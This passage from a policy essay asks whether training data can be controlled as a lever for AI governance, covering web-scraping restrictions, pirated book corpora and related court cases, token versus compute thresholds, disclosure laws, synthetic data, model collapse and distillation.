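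To keep this access, an operator must meet, or commit to meeting, four conditions, including offering a way to opt out of training and assuring sites that opting out won't hurt their ordinary search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. It is probably a good arrangement for most publishers. But these three companies' crawlers still receive the page, so its owner has to rely on the companies' promises instead of a barrier. When the new setting began, Microsoft did not yet support the robots.txt request for Bing.

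Some owners would rather be paid for access than refuse it. News Corp has licensed its articles to OpenAI, and Reddit its users' posts to Google. For smaller sites, Cloudflare has been testing Pay Per Crawl since July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the web's standard "payment required" code and a price, then sends the page once the crawler agrees to pay. Chowdhury proposes an open version that any site could run, in which crawlers sign their requests cryptographically so that the owner can identify them. He acknowledges that it can't stop a scraper that doesn't sign. It also can't control what a paying customer does with the text afterwards, which is left to the contract.

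### Copies already in circulation

All these measures affect only new pages, not the enormous number that people have already copied.

C4, one of the three corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited, comes from a crawl of April 2019. They report that website owners have since closed off part of it, but the text is still in C4, and people have downloaded each of the three corpora at least 100,000 times. A developer that respects the new restrictions will leave that text out, but one that doesn't can train on all of it without sending any requests to the original websites.

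Common Crawl has collected hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and adds billions more in a typical monthly crawl. FineWeb, a dataset that the AI company Hugging Face made by cleaning and deduplicating English text from Common Crawl, has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens since its release in 2024. That is more text than Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, and it would fit on about four large hard drives. Anyone can download it for free, and website owners cannot remove their pages from copies that others already hold.

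Some owners seem to have tried to withdraw too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl, and found about 353,000 robots.txt files that mentioned Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so the researchers suspect that these owners added the rule after their pages had been archived, but they couldn't observe when each file changed. CommonPool leaves owners some control over their images because it lists only the addresses, and each user has to fetch the images from the original sites, which can refuse. A text corpus such as FineWeb includes the text itself in the download, so sites have no similar chance to refuse.

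Text that has already been collected loses value with age. It contains no news, software documentation or slang from after the last crawl, so a company that wants its chatbot to know about current events needs new pages. Site owners who cut off access to them have bargaining power over such companies. But old text is nearly as good as new for training the general abilities that might worry a government, because grammar, chemistry and the older programming languages haven't changed much since 2024.

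### No equivalent of TSMC or ASML

Data would have a chokepoint like the one in chips if some company controlled text that everyone needed and couldn't replace.

Google can collect more of the open web than its competitors. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* reports that over two months Googlebot reached almost twice as many pages as its nearest competitors. PPC Land puts the figure at 1.70 times as many as ClaudeBot and 1.76 times as many as GPTBot, while Cloudflare's chief executive has claimed 3.2 times as many as OpenAI. The size of the lead evidently depends on the measure, and Cloudflare is campaigning for Google to separate its search and AI crawlers. But Britain's competition authority has also said that Google can use publishers' content in ways its competitors can't match.

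Even with a 3.2-fold advantage, Google's position is quite different from ASML's. If ASML refuses to sell a lithography machine, the customer goes without. Google can collect more pages than its rivals because it is hard to exclude, but it can't keep them from collecting the same pages. It can refuse to share the archives that it alone holds, such as its users' email, though competitors have built strong models without them.

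Cloudflare comes closer to controlling access, since it handles traffic for a fifth of web domains and can block visitors. A government could conceivably order it to block a particular developer. The order wouldn't cover the other four fifths of domains or archived copies of the pages behind Cloudflare, and the developer could hire someone else to fetch those pages. Many open corpora depend on a single non-profit, Common Crawl. Closing it would slow the supply of new text to developers that can't run their own crawlers, but other people would still have copies of the existing archive.

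Companies that sell human-written examples and ratings are also few, and Hausenloy and colleagues name Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen among them. But these companies mostly organise the work of people a developer could hire directly. Sastry and colleagues rated the concentration of data supply as low, and the newer evidence gives little reason to change that rating.

### Pirated books in training sets

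The use of books in AI training has shown that copyright and paid access offer little protection once a complete digital collection is circulating, even though they are supposed to make books easier to protect than web pages.

In 2020 an independent developer, Shawn Presser, published Books3, a set of 196,640 books in plain text from a private pirate site. The research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a popular open training corpus, and Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model lists Books3 among the training data. The main host took the collection down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. By then it had been public for almost three years, and copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks.

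The larger pirate collections have been just as hard to contain. Library Genesis, or LibGen, offers millions of books and scientific papers, and volunteers maintain mirrors of it in several countries. Anna's Archive, launched in 2022, combines LibGen with other collections and publishes everything in bulk for others to copy. Its operators said in January 2025 that they had given about 30 companies high-speed access, most of them Chinese and most developing language models. Nobody has verified that claim, but the Chinese company DeepSeek named Anna's Archive as a source of e-books in a 2024 paper on one of its models. In early 2026 the site lost its main web address and continued at others.

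American companies used the same libraries. Authors suing Meta said in court filings that it had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes through Anna's Archive. The file-sharing software used for such downloads usually uploads pieces of a file to other users at the same time, so downloading a collection can also help spread it.

Training data can also leak from the companies that produce it. In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of material on confidential client projects in documents that anyone with the link could open. In spring 2026, Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training examples, said it had been affected by an attack on users of the open-source software LiteLLM. Such incidents don't necessarily release a whole dataset, but they show that every company that handles the data must work continually to keep it private.

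### What courts can order

The most important American case so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024. The court found that Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies of books from LibGen later that year, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Anthropic then bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

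In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of language models on copyrighted books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also accepted the company's scanning of books it had bought, but not its downloading of pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he sent that part of the case towards trial. On this reasoning, any developer that can afford to buy and scan a book may train on it without a licence.

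Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, and the court gave preliminary approval the same month. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. The number of works is far smaller than the seven million files, partly because of duplicates and partly because only works with a timely American copyright registration and a standard book number qualified. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries, and any copies, within 30 days of final judgment, except where the law requires it to keep evidence. It received no licence for future training, and authors kept the right to sue over its models' output.

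A payment of that size will make other companies careful about where they get their books. But the settlement does little to keep people from the data, because it covers only Anthropic's own copies. LibGen still has the books, and so does everyone who copied them from LibGen. The terms also don't require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model.

An authority with the necessary powers can act against a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. This works when one company holds the only copies of the model. It would not have worked for the first LLaMA, which Meta trained partly on Books3. Someone leaked its parameters online within weeks of its release to researchers in 2023, and people then copied and shared the model as they had Books3.

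Other courts have set different limits. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, and he left undecided a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

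In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty had dropped its complaint about training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain, and the judge held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, which the models could reproduce almost word for word. Both decisions were open to appeal. For now, a developer can considerably reduce its legal exposure by choosing where to train.

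### The case for a public data trust

Some researchers think a state could do better by becoming the main supplier of data than by trying to prohibit copying. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust that would collect web text and human ratings of model outputs, then license them to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. An author who withdraws one book has no bargaining power, because the model will be about as good without it, but a trust that negotiated over almost everyone's data could demand royalties, audits or limits on how companies release their models.

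The trust would need to know that its customers trained only on its data. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data, so that a model trained on it would give the planted response to each input. The developer would also hand over its checkpoints, and the trust would repeat selected stretches of training, much as a verifier would under proof-of-training-data. Finally, the company that runs the data centre would check that the deployed model's digital fingerprint matches that of the model the trust checked. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the planted pairs to work reliably, and that the check on training has no formal guarantee against cheating. The fingerprint check needs the cooperation of whoever owns the chips, so even this scheme for controlling data depends partly on control of compute.

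The trust's proponents consider an outright ban on scraping infeasible and harmful to research and archiving, and they don't expect to stop small teams from collecting text and training on it. The trust would also have to give developers copies of its data to train on, and it could then punish only the leaks it discovered. It would instead rely on making compliance attractive. Most web text comes without a licence, so a developer that uses it risks a lawsuit, and the trust could offer the same text without that risk.

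Chan and colleagues also suggest that acting on data costs less than acting on compute. They accept that compute is in some ways easier for a government to control because it is physical, but say that stronger intervention, such as a national research cloud, would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The comparison is unfair because a research cloud requires buying computing power for academics. A government that licenses chip exports or requires reports from data centres doesn't have to buy the chips, although the rules may cost chip makers a good deal in lost sales. The trust would have to crawl the web continually, curate the results and repeat parts of many commercial training runs. Chan and colleagues describe verification as expensive, with a large computing cost, but don't estimate the total, so the claim that data is the cheaper lever is unsupported.

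The trust's national scope is a more serious difficulty, because countries disagree about whether developers need permission. Japanese law has allowed copying for data analysis since 2019, including for commercial purposes, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore has a similar exception for anyone with lawful access to a work, and a contract can't override it. The European Union permits commercial text and data mining unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. American courts decide case by case under the fair-use doctrine. A developer that found the trust's terms too expensive could train in Japan or Singapore on a copy of FineWeb, quite possibly without breaking any local law.

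The home country could then refuse to let the developer sell the resulting model there. The European Union's AI Act already does something similar. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, and a recital states that this should apply wherever they trained the model. Companies with many European customers have a strong reason to comply, and this is probably the most effective way to exclude developers from public data by law. But the penalty applies only to sales, so a group that trains a model for its own use, or a foreign military that never meant to sell one, loses nothing by ignoring the rule.

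## Whether a dataset can be measured well enough to regulate

A developer can easily measure the size of its dataset by counting the tokens, and a law could impose extra duties on any model trained on more than a set number of them, much as existing laws do for FLOP. Such a threshold would be useful only if models above it tended to be more capable or more dangerous than those below it. Dataset size is weakly related to capability and danger, and the relation keeps weakening as developers get better at choosing what to train on.

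### What a token count leaves out

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts the text up. Meta changed tokenisers between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and its Llama 3 paper reports that the average token in a sample of English grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. A corpus of 8.5 trillion tokens under the new tokeniser would come to about 10.6 trillion under the old one, so the choice of tokeniser could decide whether it exceeded a 10-trillion-token limit. Counting bytes avoids this problem, but byte counts vary with language and medium. The usual encoding takes one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic one and three for most Chinese characters, and an hour of video takes far more bytes than a shelf of textbooks. Gupta and colleagues, who want regulators to pay more attention to data, concede that nobody has settled what a "data point" is.

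Web datasets also contain repeated text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a 24-trillion-token corpus that still contains many near-duplicates because its makers never checked for duplicates across the whole collection. Another corpus in the same paper, Nemotron-CC, has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by rephrasing other documents. A legal limit on dataset size would have to define how similar two pages must be to count as one and whether a paraphrase counts as new data.

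Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once, so the amount of text it reads can exceed the size of the dataset. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes runs in which a model reads 3 billion tokens twice, for a total of 6 billion. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models for up to 100 billion tokens on a sample of about 670 million, or roughly 150 passes. If a law counted all the text a model reads, it would measure one factor in the 6 × parameters × tokens rule for training compute and ignore the model's size. If it counted only distinct text, a developer could stay under the limit by repeating data, although earlier research that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes.

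An inspector can check a FLOP total calculated from parameters and tokens against the chips used and how long they ran. If the two don't match, something is wrong with the declaration. There is no similar physical check for a count of distinct tokens, so the inspector has to rely on the developer's records, and the methods for verifying those are still experimental.

### Better models from less data

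The most useful evidence on dataset size comes from experiments that hold everything else fixed. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) provides 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl and a standard training recipe at each of five scales. Researchers choose which text to keep, train a model with the recipe and run it on 53 tests. All models at a given scale have the same size and train on the same number of tokens, so they use the same compute, and differences in score come mostly from the choice of text.

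Li and colleagues removed spam and duplicates from their own dataset with simple rules. They then trained a small classifier to recognise text that resembles good answers to instructions and questions, and kept only the documents it scored highest. To decide how much to keep, they trained models of about 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each and averaged the results of 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping the top 20% of documents gave 38.7, the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 10% gave 41.0, so halving the dataset improved the model with the same amount of training compute.

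The examples used to teach the classifier what good text looks like mattered even more. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles instead and again kept 10% of the documents, the score fell to 35.7, and with another common reference set it fell to 34.7. A regulator could not have told from the sizes of these datasets that one scored six points higher than another. Li and colleagues say they couldn't properly study variation between repeated runs, so the small steps between 38.7 and 41.0 are less certain than the gap between reference sets.

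The finished dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the original pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. MAP-Neo, another open model of the same size, was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens and scored 57.1%. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as the first model, and scored 66.2%, 2.5 points higher. These three models differ in more than their data, and MMLU is an easy test by 2026 standards, but the comparison fits the controlled results.

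Later experiments mostly support this. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens from web datasets, chosen either by a filter or at random, and the filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tests. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a lightly filtered corpus about 71% larger than a standard one brought no matching gain in ability. That evidence is limited because the models were trained on only 10.6 billion of the corpus's 42.4 billion tokens, so the experiment tested the average quality of the text more than the value of having extra text.

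But filtering can make a model worse when the developer has enough compute. Mohri and colleagues compared a raw sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, training models on each for as many passes as were useful. With little compute, the raw sample was the worst choice. With enough passes and at least 330 million parameters, models trained on it beat those trained on any of the filtered versions. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models. A frontier developer would reach this reversal very late. They estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool might overtake its filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 26,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found a related effect at much lower compute. Past about 10²¹ FLOP, training only on text from the top quality tier made results worse,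 probably because the model had run out of new text in that tier and begun to overfit.

Whether removing text from a dataset helps or hurts depends on how much compute the developer has, so a regulator can't interpret a token count without also knowing the FLOP total. This makes a token threshold harder to use than if smaller datasets were simply better, which a regulator could adjust for.

Data quality is hard to measure because it has no agreed unit. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual filters, in which a classifier learns to tell a small set of chosen documents from ordinary web text, then scores and ranks all other documents on that basis. The scores therefore depend on which documents were chosen. Human judgement is not much better, since Li and colleagues found that it had only limited value for picking good training text.

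### A limit of 10 trillion tokens

Suppose a law applied to every model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. It would catch Llama 3 8B, which runs on a good laptop and was well behind the leading systems when Meta released it in April 2024. The rule gives it a training compute of

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The law would also miss a much more powerful model. Meta could have used the compute of Llama 3.1 405B to train a larger model on less text:

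6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (9.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model would have cost more to run but probably been only slightly worse. Meta found that at large compute budgets, prediction error is not very sensitive to the exact balance between parameters and tokens. A developer could therefore avoid a token limit with little loss in performance.

| Model | Tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens? | Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP? |
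|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | Yes | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | No |
| Hypothetical 650-billion-parameter model | 9.7 trillion | No | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

A FLOP threshold of 10²⁵ sorts the two correctly, though one of 10²⁶ would miss both.

A token limit can sometimes catch a capable model that a FLOP threshold misses. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which competed with the best models of late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, so training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 10-trillion-token limit would have caught it, but a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would not. However, the token limit would also catch Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and any other small model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, so the regulator would need another way to distinguish them from models like DeepSeek-V3.

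### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. For that decision, Annex XIII of the Act lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of business and individual users. The annex mentions tokens as a possible measure of the dataset but gives no threshold or method for measuring quality. Officials can therefore consider dataset size among other factors, but no dataset size automatically triggers the duties.

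California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but no threshold for data. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Proposals for international agreements use the same unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and the four that give figures all express them in operations or chip speed. Their thresholds for prohibiting a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Using FLOP gives negotiators a definite quantity to argue about, but it doesn't establish what level is dangerous.

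Lawmakers have used dataset size for public disclosure. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. For text, developers tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, so the 3.8-trillion-token dataset from DataComp-LM would fall in the same box as a specialist collection of 2 billion tokens. Developers must give more detail about sources, and most have to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content.

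California's AB 2013, which applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians, requires a summary covering 12 topics, including the number of data points in the datasets. Developers may give a general range, or an estimate if a dataset keeps changing. The law doesn't define a data point, so one company could count tokens and another web pages, and their answers for the same text could differ by a factor of a thousand.

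### How much developers have disclosed

The European duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed the five summaries they could find by March. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss project Apertus, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Small teams managed to produce good summaries, so the work involved is a poor excuse for large developers not to.

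Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published that December. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, and he describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

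In California, OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) finds them rather general. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. xAI's summary also names only broad groups. These summaries show roughly where a company gets its data, but not what went into any particular model.

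The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would have to enforce it through its general statute on unfair competition. It also may not survive in its present form. xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and destroys trade secrets. According to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026), the company complained that disclosure would give competitors a "roadmap". In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that decision on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

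A broad ruling for the company could damage compute rules too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts are worried about the disclosure requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which depend on the same power to make companies publish information. Still, the trade-secret argument is probably stronger against publishing a detailed description of a dataset than against publishing a FLOP total, because competitors would learn much less from the total.

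### FLOP is a worsening measure too

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that developers need less compute every year to reach the same ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this annual improvement that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. After three years at the low end, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 3.7 × 10²³, or about eleven days on a thousand H100 chips. At the high end it would take 4.6 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 could do in a day and a half. Few people would expect the highest rate to last for three years, but even the lowest makes a fixed threshold obsolete fairly soon. A government can lower the threshold, but it then has to monitor smaller clusters and more developers. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

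Developers and users can also improve a model after pre-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and that training on another model's outputs can also save compute. They can also let the model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but might need only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many answers. None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* compares attaches any duty to this later use of compute.

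Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give measured examples in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it used a method that generates and combines many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens in its answers. Software that gives a model tools, or divides a task among several copies of it, can also raise performance without further training.

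One possible repair is to combine both kinds of compute in a single score. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum:

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(compute used in answering)

It calls this measure imperfect. The measure is hard to use in practice because the user decides how much compute to use on an answer, often long after the developer has released the model. A regulator could set a score for a company's own service, but not for a model that anyone can download.

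Tokens are no better than FLOP as a measure, because a token threshold has the same problems. Efficient developers need less text as well as less compute, fine-tuning datasets are tiny, and letting a model reason for longer when it answers adds nothing to its training set. These problems are good reasons to use FLOP only to decide which models to examine more closely, and to rely on tests of the models themselves after that.

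### Volume or content

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make the most systematic case that compute limits will lose their force. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leading developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit as chips improve 1.4-fold a year per dollar and algorithms 2.8-fold. Prediction error follows a formula fitted to earlier language models:

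error = 1,070 ÷ *C*^0.155 + 1.7

Here *C* is effective compute, meaning FLOP adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute removes. Both start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader's advantage peaks at about 0.20 after just over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten, even though the leader is by then spending about 340,000 times as much. Each doubling of compute reduces the error by less as the error approaches 1.7.

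It is uncertain how far this applies to dangerous abilities. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that models with nearly the same average error can differ greatly in skill, especially when systems compete, and that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may break the pattern. Their evidence from real models is also mixed. Models at a fixed price per token have been catching up with the leaders, but when the researchers used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

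Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments must either monitor far more systems or find new targets, and they mention data as one possibility, along with algorithms and research breakthroughs. They don't say what a government should do about data, and their model doesn't support limiting its volume. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁰ FLOP is best used to train on about 18 billion tokens. Ten years of cheaper chips would raise that to roughly 100 billion, which is 1% of a 10-trillion-token limit. Such a limit would catch all other developers before the low-budget ones they worry about.

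Gupta and colleagues want regulators to consider dataset size, partly because small models can beat large ones on a narrow task. In their example, UniLSeg, a system that marks out objects in images, has 170 million parameters and scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is fair evidence against regulating by parameter count, but it doesn't show that dataset size would work better, because they don't compare the two systems' training sets. They also cite scaling research in which more data predicts better performance. But those studies vary the amount of data while keeping its source much the same, whereas a regulator has to compare developers who use very different sources.

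Gupta and colleagues' other arguments are about what the data contains. They point out that even a model with trillions of parameters may never learn to reason about chemical weapons if it has read only Shakespeare. They also warn that a few harmful documents remain a risk even among a large amount of ordinary text, because large models can memorise unusual items and reproduce them later. A token count doesn't show how dangerous the data is in either case. It also omits documents that a user supplies after training, which they count as part of the data that matters.

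In line with these arguments, they propose remedies that don't require a limit on tokens. They want developers to filter risky material, document the origins of their datasets, follow existing laws on personal data, classified information and child sexual abuse material, and test how a particular model performs with particular data. Goemans and colleagues also argue that the content of small datasets matters, citing research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. They are concerned with material such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities and records of enhanced pathogens. A few million tokens of such material could matter more to a government than another trillion from the web.

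## Data written by other models

A developer that can't find enough good text can have a model write some. This text, called synthetic data, now makes up a large part of some training sets. It makes withholding text a less effective way to control a developer. But it could also give a few companies a new kind of control, because several of the strongest models for writing it run only on their owners' servers, and the owners can refuse customers.

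### How developers make it, and how much they use

The simplest method is rephrasing. A developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia entry or questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the rewriting model needs little factual knowledge of its own. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, described a small test of the method in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. With roughly the same amount of training, an early version of Kimi K2 scored 23.8% on a test of short factual questions when trained ten times on the original text, and 28.9% when trained once on each of ten different rephrasings.

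A model can also write new material, such as textbook chapters, mathematics problems or computer programs. Developers usually give it a topic or a passage from a real source, because otherwise its outputs are too similar.

Model-written data often contains mistakes, so many developers keep only what passes a check. Meta reported in its Llama 3 paper that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code did not help and could make it worse. Meta then had the model write tests for each program, ran them, sent the failures back for correction and kept only the examples that passed. This produced about a million coding dialogues for fine-tuning. Running the tests added information the model didn't have, namely which of its programs worked. Reinforcement learning extends this idea by training directly on scored attempts.

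Several developers have reported how much model-written text they use. Alibaba reported in 2025 that earlier Qwen models had written trillions of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, including textbooks, instructions and code. Arcee AI, a small American company, reported in January 2026 that it trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. Microsoft used a similar share for Phi-4 at the end of 2024, with synthetic text making up 40% of the training mixture and rewritten web pages another 15%. Most developers publish less. OpenAI's disclosure under California law, for example, gives no amount for synthetic data.

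Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. They also found that models much larger than 8 billion parameters did not reliably write better training text, so a developer can use a fairly small model to write it.

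### What a trillion tokens cost

Writing a token takes only the forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, where training takes six. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, a trillion tokens come to

2 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Training the reference model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same trillion tokens takes

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

so writing the text adds about 2.5%.

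In practice, writing the data takes more chip time than that. If the model rephrases pages about as long as its own output, reading them doubles the arithmetic. A filter that keeps one answer in four quadruples the compute per usable token. Chips also work less efficiently when a model writes than when it trains, because the model produces tokens one after another and the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Suppose each H100 averages 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a quarter of the rate assumed earlier for training. A thousand of them would then need a week to write a trillion tokens, about 10% of the 70 days they would need to train the large model on those tokens. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that week would cost about half a million dollars.

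Many organisations can afford that, and a thousand chips are much harder to spot than sixteen thousand. Compute rules can at least cover synthetic data generation. A recital in the European Union's AI Act includes it in the training total that is compared with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The recital does not mention the compute another company used to train the model that wrote the data, which may be far larger.

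### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on it get worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. The ninth-generation model, given the start of a passage on medieval building, continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

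A bell curve shows why this happens. Suppose someone estimates the curve's average and spread from *n* samples, draws *n* new samples from the estimated curve, and starts again with those. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate,

expected variance after *t* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 samples per round, only about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. Unusual values disappear first, because a limited sample often contains none of them and the next curve, fitted to that sample, can't reproduce them. In text, these values correspond to rare facts, styles and languages.

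Shumailov and colleagues found that models collapsed when model-written text replaced all the real data in every generation, which no sensible developer would do. When they kept a tenth of the original text each time, they saw only minor damage. If collapse were unavoidable, developers would always need fresh human writing, and its owners would have a chokepoint.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out the difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relation to noisy data. When each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error. When the new data is added to everything that came before, the newest batch becomes a smaller and smaller share of the whole, and the multiple is only

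1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error stays below 1.64 times its starting value, no matter how many generations follow. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved the same way.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, argues that even one synthetic example in a thousand can eventually stop extra data from improving a model. The analysis assumes synthetic data of fixed, poorer quality, whereas developers filter their synthetic data and often generate it with a stronger model. Kang and colleagues found no decline in performance after one round of training on rephrased text, but they did find signs of decline with newly generated textbook material.

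The sensible precaution is therefore to keep plenty of real text in the training mixture. This gives the owners of that text little power, because anyone can download 18.5 trillion tokens of it in FineWeb, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Closed models and their customers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own models. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning.

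Far fewer examples can be enough for one skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The Qwen model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so the examples probably showed it how to use what it knew. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but gained little in areas the examples didn't cover, and starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples.

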